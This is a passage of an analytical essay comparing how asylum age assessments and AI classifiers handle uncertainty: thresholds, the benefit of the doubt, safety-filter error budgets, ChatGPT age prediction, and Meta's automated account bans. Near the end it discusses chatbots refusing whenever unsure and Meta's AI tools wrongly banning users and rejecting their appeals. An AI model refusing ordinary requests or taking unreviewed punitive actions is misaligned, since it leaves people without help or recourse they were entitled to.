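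Courts later established the real age in 27 cases, from documents, admissions and tapped phone calls. The minimum age was below the real age every time, by an average of 4.4 years, so Lossois and colleagues conclude that the method never overestimated age in this group.

However, all 27 turned out to be adults. The rule is meant to prevent an error that can only happen to a child, so these cases can't show how often it happens. Even if all 27 had turned out to be children and the rule had made no mistakes, the result would have been compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. The cases are better evidence against relying on the most probable age instead, because that age had no detectable correlation with the real one.

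### Presumptions of minority in law

Lawmakers and courts have written the benefit of the doubt into several kinds of rule. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child set out the broadest in its General Comment No. 6 of 2005, which said that when an assessment leaves uncertainty, states should treat someone as a child "if there is a possibility that the individual is a child". Read literally, this sets a cap of zero on the risk of treating a child as an adult. Applied to medical evidence alone, the rule would cover almost anyone whose collarbone had not reached a late stage of fusion, including many people in their early twenties.

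The European Court of Human Rights has concentrated on how states treat people while their age is in doubt. In *Darboe and Camara v Italy* (2022), the Italian authorities had housed a Gambian boy who said he was 17 in an overcrowded centre for adults for months. They relied on a wrist X-ray reported without a margin of error. The court found that Italy had violated his rights. The *Practical Guide on Age Assessment* (2025), from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), explains that the court treated the presumption of minority as an inherent part of the protection that states owe to unaccompanied people who say they are children.

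The court took a similar approach in *F.B. v Belgium* (2025), in which Belgium had ended a young woman's support as a minor after bone tests. The judges ruled against Belgium because nothing in the file showed that anyone had told her the tests needed her consent, and because the specialist interview, which might have made the tests unnecessary, came after them. They did not decide how old she was or whether the tests were reliable. Belgian officials now hold the interview before any tests.

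In France, article 388 of the civil code allows bone X-rays to determine age only if a judge authorises them and the person consents. The report must state the margin of error, X-rays alone cannot settle whether someone is a minor, and the person gets the benefit of any doubt. EUAA reports that France's Constitutional Council has upheld these rules.

The newest rule is article 25 of the EU's asylum procedure law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which has applied since June 2026. According to the EUAA, officials must assume that an applicant is a minor if the result is inconclusive or includes an age range below 18. The second condition is a more definite test than "if doubts remain".

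It also makes the outcome depend on how the doctor writes the report. The Somali man's range was 17.3 to 22.3, so an official would have to treat him as a minor. But the Texas wisdom tooth discussed earlier gave an average age of 19.5, plus or minus 1.5. That range starts at 18, even though 17% of the 17-year-olds in the same sample had such a tooth. For the presumption to protect children reliably, doctors would have to report a range that covers nearly everyone at that stage of development, rather than just the middle two-thirds.

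### When the young person refuses the test

Giving the benefit of the doubt creates a problem if people can refuse to give evidence. An adult with a fully fused collarbone would have good reason to refuse a scan, because their age would then remain in doubt. Many states therefore have a different rule for refusals.

According to *Member States' practices regarding age assessment of third country nationals*, Poland presumes adulthood when a person refuses a medical examination, but in asylum cases it presumes the applicant is a minor if the examination gives no clear result. The EU regulation now has a softer rule on refusals. Officials may presume adulthood, but the applicant can rebut this with other evidence, and the refusal alone cannot be grounds for rejecting the asylum claim.

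Belgium's rule before the regulation took effect was more neutral, in that if someone refused the test, officials decided on the evidence already in the file. This seems fairer to a frightened 16-year-old, because a refusal is weak evidence of age. A child may refuse because of past abuse, or because a smuggler told them to. The EUAA therefore advises officials to find out why someone has refused and to explain the procedure again. But if officials always ignored refusals, the only adults who took the test would be those who expected to pass as children.

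A state can also adopt a protective rule and then undermine it by relying on poor evidence. In Bulgarian asylum cases, officials must presume that an applicant is a minor if doubt remains after the expert examination. The usual examination is a wrist X-ray, which the Bulgarian authorities say can be wrong by up to two years. If officials treat the X-ray as conclusive, they will see no remaining doubt, and the presumption will never apply.

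### The UK's over-25 test

British immigration officers have to judge a claimant's age without any medical evidence. Two of them must independently find that the claimant's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest someone significantly over 18. Between 2019 and 2021 the figure was 25, and a court case led to the change.

BF, an asylum seeker from Eritrea, told officers that he was under 18. They judged him to be significantly older and detained him, and it later emerged that he had been a child. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled by a majority that the Home Office's guidance was unlawful because it did not make clear enough to officers how wide a margin of error to allow. The Home Office responded by telling officers to treat claimants as adults only if their appearance very strongly suggested that they were 25 or over.

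In July 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *BF (Eritrea)*. It held that a policy is unlawful if it directs officials to break the law, and that this one did not. It also held that the Home Office had no duty to write guidance that removed every risk of a mistake. The Home Office then returned to the lower test. The court decided only that this test was lawful, so the case does not show that it was the better policy.

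We can estimate the change's effect with invented numbers. Suppose officers' guesses follow a bell curve around the true age with a standard deviation of three years, and that officers take "significantly over 18" to mean 21 or more.

| | Treated as an adult if they look 21 | Treated as an adult if they look 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A 17-year-old treated as an adult | 9% | 0.4% |
| A 22-year-old treated as a child | 37% | 84% |

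The higher test would prevent most errors against 17-year-olds and send most 22-year-olds into the children's system until someone assessed them more fully. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a refugee charity, wants the Home Office to bring back the over-25 test because officers still treat children as adults, according to EIN's *Home Office releases asylum age dispute statistics*.

Both versions give the claimant the benefit of the doubt, but neither caps the error rate. The Home Office did not choose 25, or the words "very strongly", by measuring how often officers misjudge 17-year-olds and setting the test to keep that rate below a limit. Overconfident officers can still misjudge many children as adults, even when the test is demanding.

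### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the user is active. If the model is not confident, ChatGPT applies the under-18 settings, which restrict material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. An adult who gets these settings by mistake can remove them by proving their age with a selfie.

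OpenAI's default favours possible minors, as the EU's presumption does, but an adult can correct the error far more easily. An adult misclassified as a minor loses access to some content for a few minutes, so it is reasonable to tolerate many more errors against adults than in an asylum system.

However, the correction works in only one direction, because adults who want unrestricted answers will complain, while a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult has no reason to. OpenAI therefore can't use the number of complaints to judge how well the default protects minors. It needs to know what share of minors the model classifies as adults, which it can measure only on users whose ages it has established in some other way.

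### Budgeting for misses

In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) cap the graver error for AI filters that must allow or block a message without consulting a human. They treat a miss as the critical failure and over-refusal as less serious. The developer caps the share of allowed messages that are harmful, at 5% for example, and the filter allows as many messages as it can within that cap.

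If the scores were perfectly calibrated, the developer could set the threshold at 5%. Messoudi and Mansar don't assume they are, so they test each possible threshold on labelled examples that the developer has held back.

1. The developer lists the thresholds in advance, from the strictest to the most permissive.
2. For each one, the developer counts how many examples the filter would allow, and how many of those are harmful.
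3. The developer calculates how likely such a low count would be if the true share of harmful messages were right at the budget. If the chance is 10% or less, the threshold passes.
4. At the first failure the developer stops, and uses the most permissive threshold that passed.

They compared this with two simpler methods on 47 combinations of model and dataset, some of which involved filtering documents instead of messages. A threshold set equal to the budget broke it in 42% of the results they could measure, sometimes badly. In the worst case, with a budget of 5%, about 78% of the items below the threshold were ones the filter should have caught. A threshold chosen because it had met the budget on past data broke it in 52% of results, though usually by a little. The tested thresholds broke it in 8%.

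The extra safety limits when the method can be used. With a 5% budget, it found an acceptable threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations. In the others, a message filter would have to block everything. Certifying a strict budget also takes a lot of data. Even if no allowed example is harmful, the developer needs at least 45 allowed examples to certify a 5% budget, and about 23,000 to certify a budget of 1 in 10,000.

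Neyman and Pearson's rule would cap the share of *harmful messages* that the filter allows. The budget instead caps the share of *allowed messages* that are harmful, which also depends on how common harmful messages are. In Messoudi and Mansar's moderation and safety datasets, between 44% and 67% of items were harmful, so a filter had to catch most of them to stay within the budget. If only 1 message in 10,000 were harmful, a filter could allow every message, including all the harmful ones, and stay far below a 5% budget. A company that wants to limit misses of a rare harm should cap the share of harmful messages that its filter misses.

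### Apple's 30 matches

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to compare photos that users were uploading to iCloud with a database of known child abuse images, using digital fingerprints that occasionally match by accident. To cap the risk of wrongly accusing someone, Apple planned to make it technically impossible for its staff to see any matches until an account had about 30. Reviewers would then check the matches and report confirmed cases to the US centre for missing and exploited children.

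Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging an account to be below one in a trillion per year. Requiring many matches is a powerful way to achieve that. If one innocent photo in a million matches by accident, someone with a million photos should expect about one false match, but the chance of 30 is extremely small. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be in a burst of nearly identical photos.

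Apple's plan put no limit on misses. The case of someone with 20 known abuse images would never have reached a reviewer. Apple paused the plan within weeks, after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other kinds of images, and abandoned it in December 2022. A very low rate of false alarms did not answer that objection, which would apply even to a system that made no errors.

### Who gets the benefit?

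These rules all limit the graver error, but they protect different people.

| Rule | Who gets the benefit of the doubt | Who bears more of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age rule | The person who may be a child | Children who may have to live with an adult |
| ChatGPT's under-18 default | The user who may be a minor | Adult users |
| Messoudi and Mansar's budget | People whom harmful content could hurt | Users with harmless requests |
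| Apple's 30 matches | The innocent account holder | Children in images that nobody reviews |

In age assessment, the aim of protecting children is too vague to set a threshold, because either error may harm children. The minimum age rule favours the person whose age is in doubt. EUAA defends this by arguing that staff can usually manage the danger from a young adult in a children's home with supervision and separate sleeping arrangements, while a child in adult accommodation faces much more serious risks.

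"Give the claimant the benefit of the doubt" is also ambiguous. In one of the EUAA's examples, an applicant who looks like a child claims to be an adult, possibly on a trafficker's instructions. Believing the applicant would mean treating a possible child as an adult, so the agency recommends appointing a guardian and arranging an age assessment. If the suspected trafficker later goes on trial, the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt. The criminal court might then have to treat the applicant as an adult while the care system still treats them as a child.

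An AI company deciding when to call the police has to make this choice explicitly. It could give the benefit of the doubt to the user, who may spend weeks in a cell because of a misunderstanding, or to the possible victim, who may die. Many people would refuse to trade one of these wrongs for the other. The company might want to cap both error rates, but a given classifier may have no threshold that meets both caps, just as no threshold in the invented age assessment above keeps both error rates at or below 10%. The company would then have to find better evidence or decide whose protection comes first.

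## Third view: decide on the balance of probabilities, with no favoured error

Supporters of the third view think officials should ask only whether the person is more likely to be a child or an adult, and act on the answer. They oppose deciding in advance whose protection comes first, because both age errors can hurt vulnerable young people. Officials who always resolve doubt in the claimant's favour disregard the children who have to live with a misclassified adult, and those who always resolve it the other way disregard the children they send to live among adults.

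English judges come close to this view when they rule on full age assessments. Immigration officers use a much more protective test at the border, but their decision is provisional. A court's finding can be final and, as the Home Office acknowledges, can bind every public body that deals with the person.

### Age as a question of fact

The modern approach starts with the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of A) v London Borough of Croydon* (2009), known as *A v Croydon*. Two asylum seekers wanted councils to house them as children. A, from Afghanistan, said he was 15 and a half. A paediatrician put him between 15 and 17, but Croydon's social workers assessed him as an adult. M said he was nearly 17. An immigration judge believed him, but Lambeth council maintained that he was over 20.

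The Supreme Court held that if a dispute about a person's age continues, a court has to determine the right answer. The councils had argued that they should decide age themselves, and that a court should step in only if they had acted unfairly or irrationally. But the Children Act 1989, which gives councils duties towards children in need, defines a child as a person under 18, not as a person who seems under 18 to a social worker. Lady Hale wrote that for age "There is a right or a wrong answer", whereas deciding whether a child is "in need" involves value judgements that Parliament left to councils.

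Criminal courts require far more than a 51% probability before they convict, even on a factual question such as whether the defendant fired a gun. So although a judge deciding a question of fact has no obvious reason to favour one answer, that does not determine how much proof to require. The Supreme Court settled who decides a person's age, but not who should lose if the evidence is unclear.

### No burden on either side

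That question came up in the case of CJ, a claimant from Iran whom Cardiff council had assessed as an adult. The trial judge, Mr Justice Ouseley, had strong reservations about CJ. He also thought the council's assessments had a fragile basis, and CJ had obtained three documents from Iran so quickly that they might well be genuine. Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site, reports that the judge had hoped not to rely on the burden of proof, but the case was so close that he did. He placed it on CJ, and the council won.

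In 2011 the Court of Appeal held in *CJ v Cardiff* that a judge should decide whether CJ was more probably a child or an adult, without placing a burden of proof on either him or the council. Lord Justice Pitchford wrote that there was "no hurdle which the claimant must overcome".

Judges don't calculate probabilities to the nearest percentage point, so in some close cases they can't say which answer is more likely. A burden of proof settles all of these cases in the same direction, although in theory it only settles exact ties. Without a burden of proof, the judge has to keep weighing the evidence until one answer seems slightly more likely.

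Some claimants win under this rule and others lose. Local Government Lawyer's *Sudanese refugee “more likely than not” born in year he claimed* describes a case in which the tribunal accepted that a claimant was 17. *Tribunal rejects age assessment claim against council*, from the same site, describes a case in which another Sudanese claimant, whom Haringey council had assessed as over 21, lost.

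The judge doesn't have to choose between the ages that the two sides put forward. Local Government Lawyer notes an earlier ruling by Mr Justice Langstaff that these may be opposite ends of a range, and that the court can pick an age within it. But picking the most likely age can lead to a different decision from asking whether the claimant is probably an adult. Suppose a judge thinks a claimant is 10% likely to be 16, 30% likely to be 17, 25% likely to be 18, 20% likely to be 19 and 15% likely to be 20. The most likely single age is 17, so a judge who chose that age would treat him as a child, even though he is 60% likely to be an adult.

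### What remains of the benefit of the doubt

The Court of Appeal left room for "sympathetic assessment of evidence". Judges should not expect conclusive proof of age from someone who arrived alone and without papers. Part of this is sound statistics. If 90% of the children and 95% of the adults on a boat have no passport, the lack of one multiplies the odds of adulthood by only about 1.06. A judge who counted it heavily against a boy would be mistaken.

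Judges can also use sympathy to settle close points. In the Upper Tribunal's *R (on the application of MR) v Derby City Council* (2013), social workers doubted MR, an Iranian claimant, partly because he couldn't read but said he knew his date of birth. The judges pointed out that an illiterate person can remember a date. They thought his credibility was at worst finely balanced, and they took a sympathetic approach and resolved the point in his favour. He would therefore win unless the evidence of his appearance and demeanour was strong enough to outweigh his account. Neither side bore a burden of proof, but the effect for MR was much the same as if the council had borne one.

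Sympathetic treatment helped the claimant less in the Upper Tribunal's *R (on the application of MNA) v London Borough of Croydon* (2012). MNA, from Afghanistan, said he was 17. The judge held that courts have no formal rule giving claimants the benefit of the doubt. The judge made allowances for trauma and cultural differences but still found serious problems with MNA's account. For example, MNA had given three different answers about when his mother told him his age: a year, four or five months, and three or four months before his first age assessment.

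The tribunal was more generous about the benefit of the doubt in *R (on the application of AS) v Kent County Council* (2017). It ruled that decision-makers left in doubt about whether someone is over 18 should conclude that the person is under 18. This applies only to the 18-year line, and the judges rejected AS's argument that a child whose age the evidence puts between 15 and 17 should be given the benefit of the doubt and treated as 15.

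According to the Home Office's summary of the case law for full assessments, assessors should not be predisposed to think that someone is an adult or a child. They should decide on the balance of probabilities and impose no burden of proof. If in doubt, they should conclude that the person is under 18.

These instructions conflict if "doubt" means any real uncertainty. A social worker who thinks a claimant is 70% likely to be an adult should treat him as one on the balance of probabilities, but is still in doubt. The instructions are consistent only if "doubt" means that neither answer seems more likely. The benefit of the doubt then only breaks ties in the claimant's favour. Supporters of neutrality can accept that, because at 50% the two decisions are equally likely to be wrong.

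### Adults among children, and false claims

In 2008 the Home Office proposed better age assessments to stop children and adults from living together. That aim favours neither error, since officials defeat it whether they send a child to an adult hostel or an adult to a children's home. A 22-year-old whom officials treat as 16 may also join a class of teenagers, and an adult in foster care may take a place that a child needs. Supporters of the third view want officials to give the other children affected the same weight as the claimant.

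The other practical argument for a neutral threshold is that a lenient one, under which officials accept doubtful claims, encourages false ones. Family Law, a legal journal, explained in its report of *A v Croydon* that adults have an incentive to say they are minors because councils owe more to children in need than to adults in a similar situation.

Adults clearly have an incentive to claim to be children, and some know it. In MNA's case, the judge wrote that it would be "naïve to ignore" indications in earlier cases that people in Afghanistan knew the advantages of posing as a child. But this was a judge's impression from disputes that reached court, and it doesn't show how many people lie or whether a stricter rule would deter them. Nobody seems to have measured either.

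The UK switched to the over-25 test in 2019 and back in 2021, so it might be possible to check whether leniency attracts false claims. If it does, the share of young arrivals who say they are under 18 should have risen after the first change and fallen after the second. The evidence would be hard to interpret, because the pandemic disrupted travel in the same period. The share might also rise because more real children give their true age when they expect officials to believe them.

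In individual cases, judges have criticised assessors for relying too much on motive. Derby's social workers had no reason to doubt MR's account of why he fled Iran, but they gave him no credit for it when they judged his age. The Upper Tribunal suggested that they may have thought he had an incentive to lie about his age but not about why he fled, and pointed out that refugee status is valuable too. In a later case, the Home Office's assessors thought that a claimant known as SS had raised the issue of his age to get children's services. Doughty Street Chambers, a group of barristers, reports that the tribunal rejected this and accepted that SS had not realised his recorded age was wrong until officials treated him as an adult.

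If false claims did increase, the third view would harm genuine children. Suppose a boy gives an interview that is twice as likely to come from a child as from an adult. If half of all claimants are children, he is 67% likely to be a child. If false claims reduce that share to a quarter, he is only 40% likely to be a child with the same interview, so officials treat him as an adult. A cap on the share of children whom officials treat as adults would protect him.

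### Refusing is also a decision

AI companies can favour one error without noticing it. A company whose chatbot refuses whenever it is unsure may think it has avoided a risk, but the company has considered only the harm that an answer could do. If a parent asks whether the tablets a toddler has just swallowed are dangerous, for example, a refusal could delay treatment.

OpenAI accepts much of this argument in its *Model Spec* (2025), the public guidelines for its models. It commits to giving people "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" through ChatGPT, and it wants users to have as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. Its models should follow instructions unless these fall into specific categories that require a refusal or a safer, partial answer, so a refusal needs a reason. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI adds that if it trained models to obey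 only instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Models don't always follow such guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that OpenAI's were relatively good at avoiding judgemental refusals. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged only 79% for following the guidelines as a whole.

The guidelines are not neutral between the two errors, either. When two of the most fundamental rules conflict, a model "should default to inaction". OpenAI therefore leans towards helping in ordinary cases and towards doing nothing in some of the most serious ones. The company revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

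One legal argument supports treating inaction as the default. According to a textbook from the Legal Action Group, the burden of proof generally falls on whoever wants to disturb the status quo, although this is ultimately a matter of policy. By that standard, the burden is on a user to justify getting dangerous information and on a company to justify closing an account. The principle doesn't settle the case of the boy on the English coast, because he has no existing placement to keep and needs a bed tonight.

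A company can reject the idea that refusing is automatically safe without adopting a 50% threshold. It can accept that refusing the parent is dangerous and still refuse a question about nerve gas when the probability of harm is well below 50%.

English law also gives only limited support for using 50% in AI. Lady Hale explained in *In re S-B (Children)* (2009) that courts must find past facts more likely than not, but need only a degree of likelihood for predictions. A date of birth is a past fact, but whether a chatbot user will attack a former employer is a prediction, so a judge who reasoned this way might act on a probability well below 50%. Whether a request counts as "harmful" is also often closer to Lady Hale's question of whether a child is "in need" than to the question of whether someone is 18.

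### The cost ratio behind 50%

By the expected-cost formula, an official who decides on the balance of probabilities acts as if treating a child as an adult were exactly as bad as treating an adult as a child. The third view therefore implies a cost ratio, even though it seems to avoid choosing one.

In return, the official makes the fewest total mistakes the evidence allows by choosing the likelier answer each time, provided the probabilities are calibrated. If someone is 60% likely to be an adult, treating them as an adult has a 40% chance of being wrong, and treating them as a child has a 60% chance.

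However, the mistakes may all fall on one group, even though supporters wanted a rule that didn't overlook either group of victims. Suppose 1,000 claimants each have a 60% probability of being adults. The official treats all of them as adults, including about 400 children, and never treats an adult as a child.

This rule gives equally lopsided results in AI when harms are rare. Each flag from the invented classifier described earlier had only about a 9% chance of being right, so a company that acted only above 50% would ignore every flag. It would make 100 errors instead of about 1,005, but those 100 errors would be all the harmful messages. Missing them all might be acceptable if they contained rude language, but not if they contained instructions for making a nerve agent.

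Supporters can admit that their view assigns weights to the two errors and defend equal weights as the fairest. When people disagree about which error is worse, an official who weights the errors unequally takes sides. Counting every wrong classification equally shows equal concern for everyone, much as giving each citizen one vote does, however strongly they feel.

But equal concern for people doesn't require giving every error equal weight. A doctor who cares equally about two patients still treats the more serious injury first. One adult in a children's home may put several children at some risk, while one child in adult detention may face a greater risk alone. An official who only counts wrong classifications ignores how many people each error puts at risk and how serious that risk is.

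The appeal to equal concern is most convincing when people disagree about which error is worse. The foster carer described earlier would treat someone as an adult at a 17% probability, and the refugee charity only at 95%, so 50% is at least a compromise between them. The appeal is much less convincing when people disagree only about how much worse one error is. The charity and the council both think that treating a child as an adult is the worse mistake, and even the council's threshold is 67%. If a claimant is 60% likely to be an adult, both would treat him as a child, but an official following the balance of probabilities would treat him as an adult.

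## Fourth view: let the score start an inquiry, not end it

An official who thinks a claimant is 60% likely to be an adult may feel it is too early to decide. Supporters of the fourth view agree and want the official to find out more. They think weak evidence, such as a person's face, a wisdom tooth or a classifier's score, is good enough to pick out cases for closer inquiry but not to decide them. The first three views are about where to put the threshold given the evidence already available. Supporters of the fourth think it is often more useful to ask whether better evidence is worth getting.

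### Two thresholds and a band between them

In practice this means using two thresholds. The official treats people who score below the lower one as children and people who score above the upper one as adults. For people who score between the two, the official defers the decision and provisionally treats them as either children or adults.

The UK's initial age decision works roughly like this. Officers who are unsure of a claimant's age place them in council care as a child until someone has assessed their age more fully. The Home Office reminds officers that this placement doesn't mean they have accepted the claimed age. It also warns that some of these people will turn out to be young adults living in children's services, so officers must tell the council about their doubts so that it can take precautions.

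A strict supporter of the fourth view would object to the upper threshold because two officers can still treat someone as an adult on appearance and demeanour alone, and that person gets a closer look only if somebody asks for one.

### When an inquiry is worth its cost

An inquiry takes assessors' time and keeps the young person waiting, possibly in the wrong place. It can also reach the wrong answer. It is worth doing when these drawbacks together are smaller than the expected harm from deciding now.

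For the council that thinks treating a child as an adult is twice as bad as treating an adult as a child, the two errors count as 2 units of harm and 1 unit. If someone is 60% likely to be an adult, the expected harm is 0.8 from treating them as an adult and 0.6 from treating them as a child. If an inquiry does 0.2 units of harm and always finds the truth, the council should inquire. It should decide immediately only if the probability of adulthood is below 20% or above 90%.

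The table shows the same calculation for the foster carer and the refugee charity, who have very different views of how serious the two errors are relative to each other. Each of the three considers an inquiry 0.2 times as bad as the error they think is less serious.

| | Treats as an adult, if deciding now | Wants an inquiry, if inquiries are never wrong | Wants an inquiry, if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
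| Foster carer | Above 17% | 4% to 80% | 7% to 50% |
| Council | Above 67% | 20% to 90% | 36% to 84% |
| Charity | Above 95% | 20% to 99% | 76% to 98% |

If inquiries are never wrong, all three want one whenever the probability is between 20% and 80%. The carer and the charity would disagree about all of those cases if they had to decide immediately. This makes the fourth view very attractive when people disagree about which error is worse, because they can still agree that someone should check.

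But if 10% of inquiries reach the wrong answer, there is no case in which the carer and the charity both prefer an inquiry. At 60%, the charity would rather treat the person as a child straight away than accept a one-in-ten chance that an inquiry sends a child to live among adults. The carer would rather treat the person as an adult straight away, because an inquiry could also place an adult among children. How well the fourth view works therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of the inquiries.

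### The Merton assessment

The UK's fuller inquiry is named after a 2003 High Court case, *B v London Borough of Merton*. Judges have added to its requirements since then, and the Home Office summarises them for its staff. Assessors only have to investigate as far as is reasonable in each case, so the requirements are not a rigid checklist. A borderline case usually involves these steps.

1. Two trained social workers explain what the assessment is for. They provide an interpreter if necessary and offer the young person an *appropriate adult*, someone who attends to support them.
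2. They ask open questions about the young person's family, schooling and recent years, and take breaks if the person is tired or distressed.
3. They consider documents and the views of people who know the young person. A teacher who has seen consistent behaviour over a long period usually carries more weight than an impression from an interview.
4. If they are leaning towards "adult", they explain what counts against the young person and let them respond before the decision is final.
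5. They give reasons for their conclusion, including the main points against the young person.

Lawyers call the fourth step a "minded-to" session. It matters because a boy whose dates don't add up may be lying, or he may have converted them wrongly from another calendar, and the social workers can't tell which until they ask him. Local Government Lawyer's *Greater flexibility for local authorities in age assessments* describes a 2022 case in which Brent council left this step out when it assessed a young Sudanese refugee. The High Court ruled that the council had acted unlawfully, and sent the case to the Upper Tribunal to decide his age rather than cancelling the assessment.

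### What the inquiry costs

The National Age Assessment Board, part of the Home Office, carries out some Merton assessments for councils. The Baobab Centre's *New RMCC Briefing Raises Concerns About the National Age Assessment Board (NAAB)* reports that campaigners put the cost at about £20,000 each. The government has not confirmed this figure, and a minister said only that the board's costs are unpublished (Parallel Parliament, *National Age Assessment Board*, 2025). If the campaigners are right, assessing all of the roughly 6,400 people in age disputes in a year would cost about £128 million.

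The campaigners also say that the board's assessments took 54.6 days on average and that only 14% met the 28-day target. NatCen's *Evaluation of the National Age Assessment Board (NAAB)* (2026), a study for the Home Office based on staff interviews, found that some councils had waited several months for a result and paid more because of the delay. Councils also struggled to find interpreters and appropriate adults.

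Legal challenges take much longer. In June 2026 the Upper Tribunal heard the case of an Eritrean who says he was born in April 2007. By his account he was 16 when he arrived in March 2024 and still 17 when the board decided his age a year later. He would have been 19 by the time of the hearing, too old for a children's home whatever the judge decided.

A destitute claimant whom officers have judged to be an adult usually starts in adult accommodation. If he tells the staff there that he is a child, they must contact a Home Office team that aims to reply within 24 hours, according to the Home Office's *Standard Operating Procedure* (2026). The team tells them what age decisions officials have already made, but doesn't reassess him. If the staff have no concerns of their own and there is no new information, they direct him to a lawyer or the council, so a boy who is too frightened or confused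 to seek their help may never get an inquiry.

Councils often house people while assessing them. But the refugee charity HIAS+JCORE warns in its *Age assessments full briefing, January 2026* (2026) that children can spend months or years in adult settings or without school and specialist help. EIN reports that 377 of the people officers judged to be adults in the second half of 2025 still had a full assessment pending when the Home Office published its figures.

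### Human review, identity checks and verified access

AI companies can also find out more before they act. They can ask a human to review the case, though this doesn't remove the need for a threshold. OpenAI's reviewers examined the Tumbler Ridge account, and the company still had to decide how much evidence justified calling the police.

A company can use an identity check to answer a narrower question. For example, adults can remove ChatGPT's under-18 settings with a selfie. This works because the company needs to know only one fact about the user, and the user can prove it in minutes.

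With *verified access*, the company makes its inquiry before the user asks anything. A vaccine researcher may need to ask questions identical to an attacker's, so even a better classifier can't tell the two apart from the text alone. The company can instead check where she works and what she works on, then give her account answers that it refuses to others. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who ask a certain question about a virus want to cause harm, but only 1 in a million of those with a confirmed laboratory post do. The same score then indicates a much lower probability of harm for a verified account.

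Verification has its own errors. Someone could steal a verified account, and a real scientist could have bad intentions. Students and independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them, so they would still get false alarms. A company may decide that some answers are too dangerous to give even when the chance of misuse is 1 in a million.

### Does a second look correct the first?

The UK's chief inspector of borders examined age decisions between July 2024 and February 2025. EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age* quotes his findings. Inspectors saw some immigration officers question people sensitively and give detailed reasons. Others were adversarial or based their decisions on generic physical features and on demeanour that could mean several things. Some focused on the claimant's general credibility, which should not affect the initial decision.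 The policy at the time already required a second officer to judge independently.

The first stage could improve if officers learned which of their decisions social workers later reversed. But Bolt (2025), in *Inspection report published*, found a "surprising lack of curiosity" about those cases. The prevailing view was that officers had nothing to learn from the later assessments because the two processes were so different. A social worker with several weeks does have evidence that an officer at Dover doesn't, but if officers keep misreading the same kind of face or manner, the reversals are one of the few ways they could find out. The Home Office accepted all eight of Bolt's recommendations and, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, has started work on quality checks and feedback.

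Bolt considered the fuller assessments more careful, though "still not guaranteed to get it right". A study by the charity Young Roots, summarised by EIN, suggests one reason. In a sample of social workers' reports, assessors relied most on physical appearance and drew no conclusions from 66% of the possible signs of age they recorded. Drawing no conclusion from a fact isn't always a mistake, since many facts about a person's life are weak evidence of their age. But an assessor who spends weeks collecting evidence and then relies mainly on appearance is largely repeating what the immigration officer did.

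A second look is therefore likely to help only if it brings in new evidence and the assessors use it. The Merton process gives them good opportunities to do so. It is harder to establish whether assessors are right more often than the officers, because most of these young people never get a reliable document showing their age.

### Meta's account bans

In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI more responsibility for deciding which Facebook and Instagram accounts break its rules and for handling appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on New York Times reporting to describe what happened to some banned users.

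Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but had no success until a newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review.

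Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If the figures are right, Meta has a good reason to use the new tools for first decisions. But where human staff would have made 1,000 mistakes, the tools would still make 870, and the people harmed by those mistakes need a way to get them corrected. The use of older tools isn't much of a defense of the five bans, because a working appeal would have reversed them if they were wrong, whichever tool made them.

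The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, had considered these problems a month earlier in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent ban. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The board agreed with the ban but raised serious concerns about how Meta bans people in general.

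More than 750 public comments met the board's terms for submission. Most came from users who didn't understand their bans or thought them wrong, and many said their appeals had failed within moments. The board acknowledged that these accounts are anecdotal. People with a grievance are also the most likely to write in, so the comments can't show how often Meta bans people wrongly. They are better evidence that many users could not find out why they had lost their accounts or get a person to review the decision.

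The board concluded that an appeal is not effective if it repeats "the same automated process, expecting different results with the same inputs". It wants users to be able to give written reasons and companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough for a permanent ban. Rodney's case shows why the written reasons matter. The posts may have broken the rules, so someone reviewing only the posts would have reached the same conclusion every time, without learning that she hadn't posted them.

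These are principles for the industry, not formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot. Meta therefore has no specific changes from this decision to accept or reject.

### Reviewers who follow the score

Critics argue that human review often adds little because reviewers tend to go along with the first decision. If a classifier scores an account 0.97 for fraud, a moderator with hundreds of cases may see fraud in whatever the account has posted. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 false alarms and would clear 900 of them if they looked properly. If they accept the score without looking properly in half the cases, they clear only 450, though the company can still say that a human checked all 1,000.

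Courts have recognised the same risk in age assessment. The Home Office advises that social workers who reassess someone should not know what the earlier assessors concluded, because knowing could bias them. An AI company could likewise hide the score until the reviewer has recorded an opinion.

Hiding the score only partly solves the problem, because the reviewer still knows that the classifier flagged the case. The second immigration officer is in a similar position. The first officer refers a case for a second opinion only after concluding that the person is an adult, so the second officer can infer that conclusion from the referral.

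When harm is rare, reviewers may develop the opposite habit of clearing almost everything. If only 9% of flags are right, a reviewer who does this will usually be correct but may start to miss the real threats. A company can measure both habits by adding cases already known to be harmful or harmless to the queue.

### Delay as a harm

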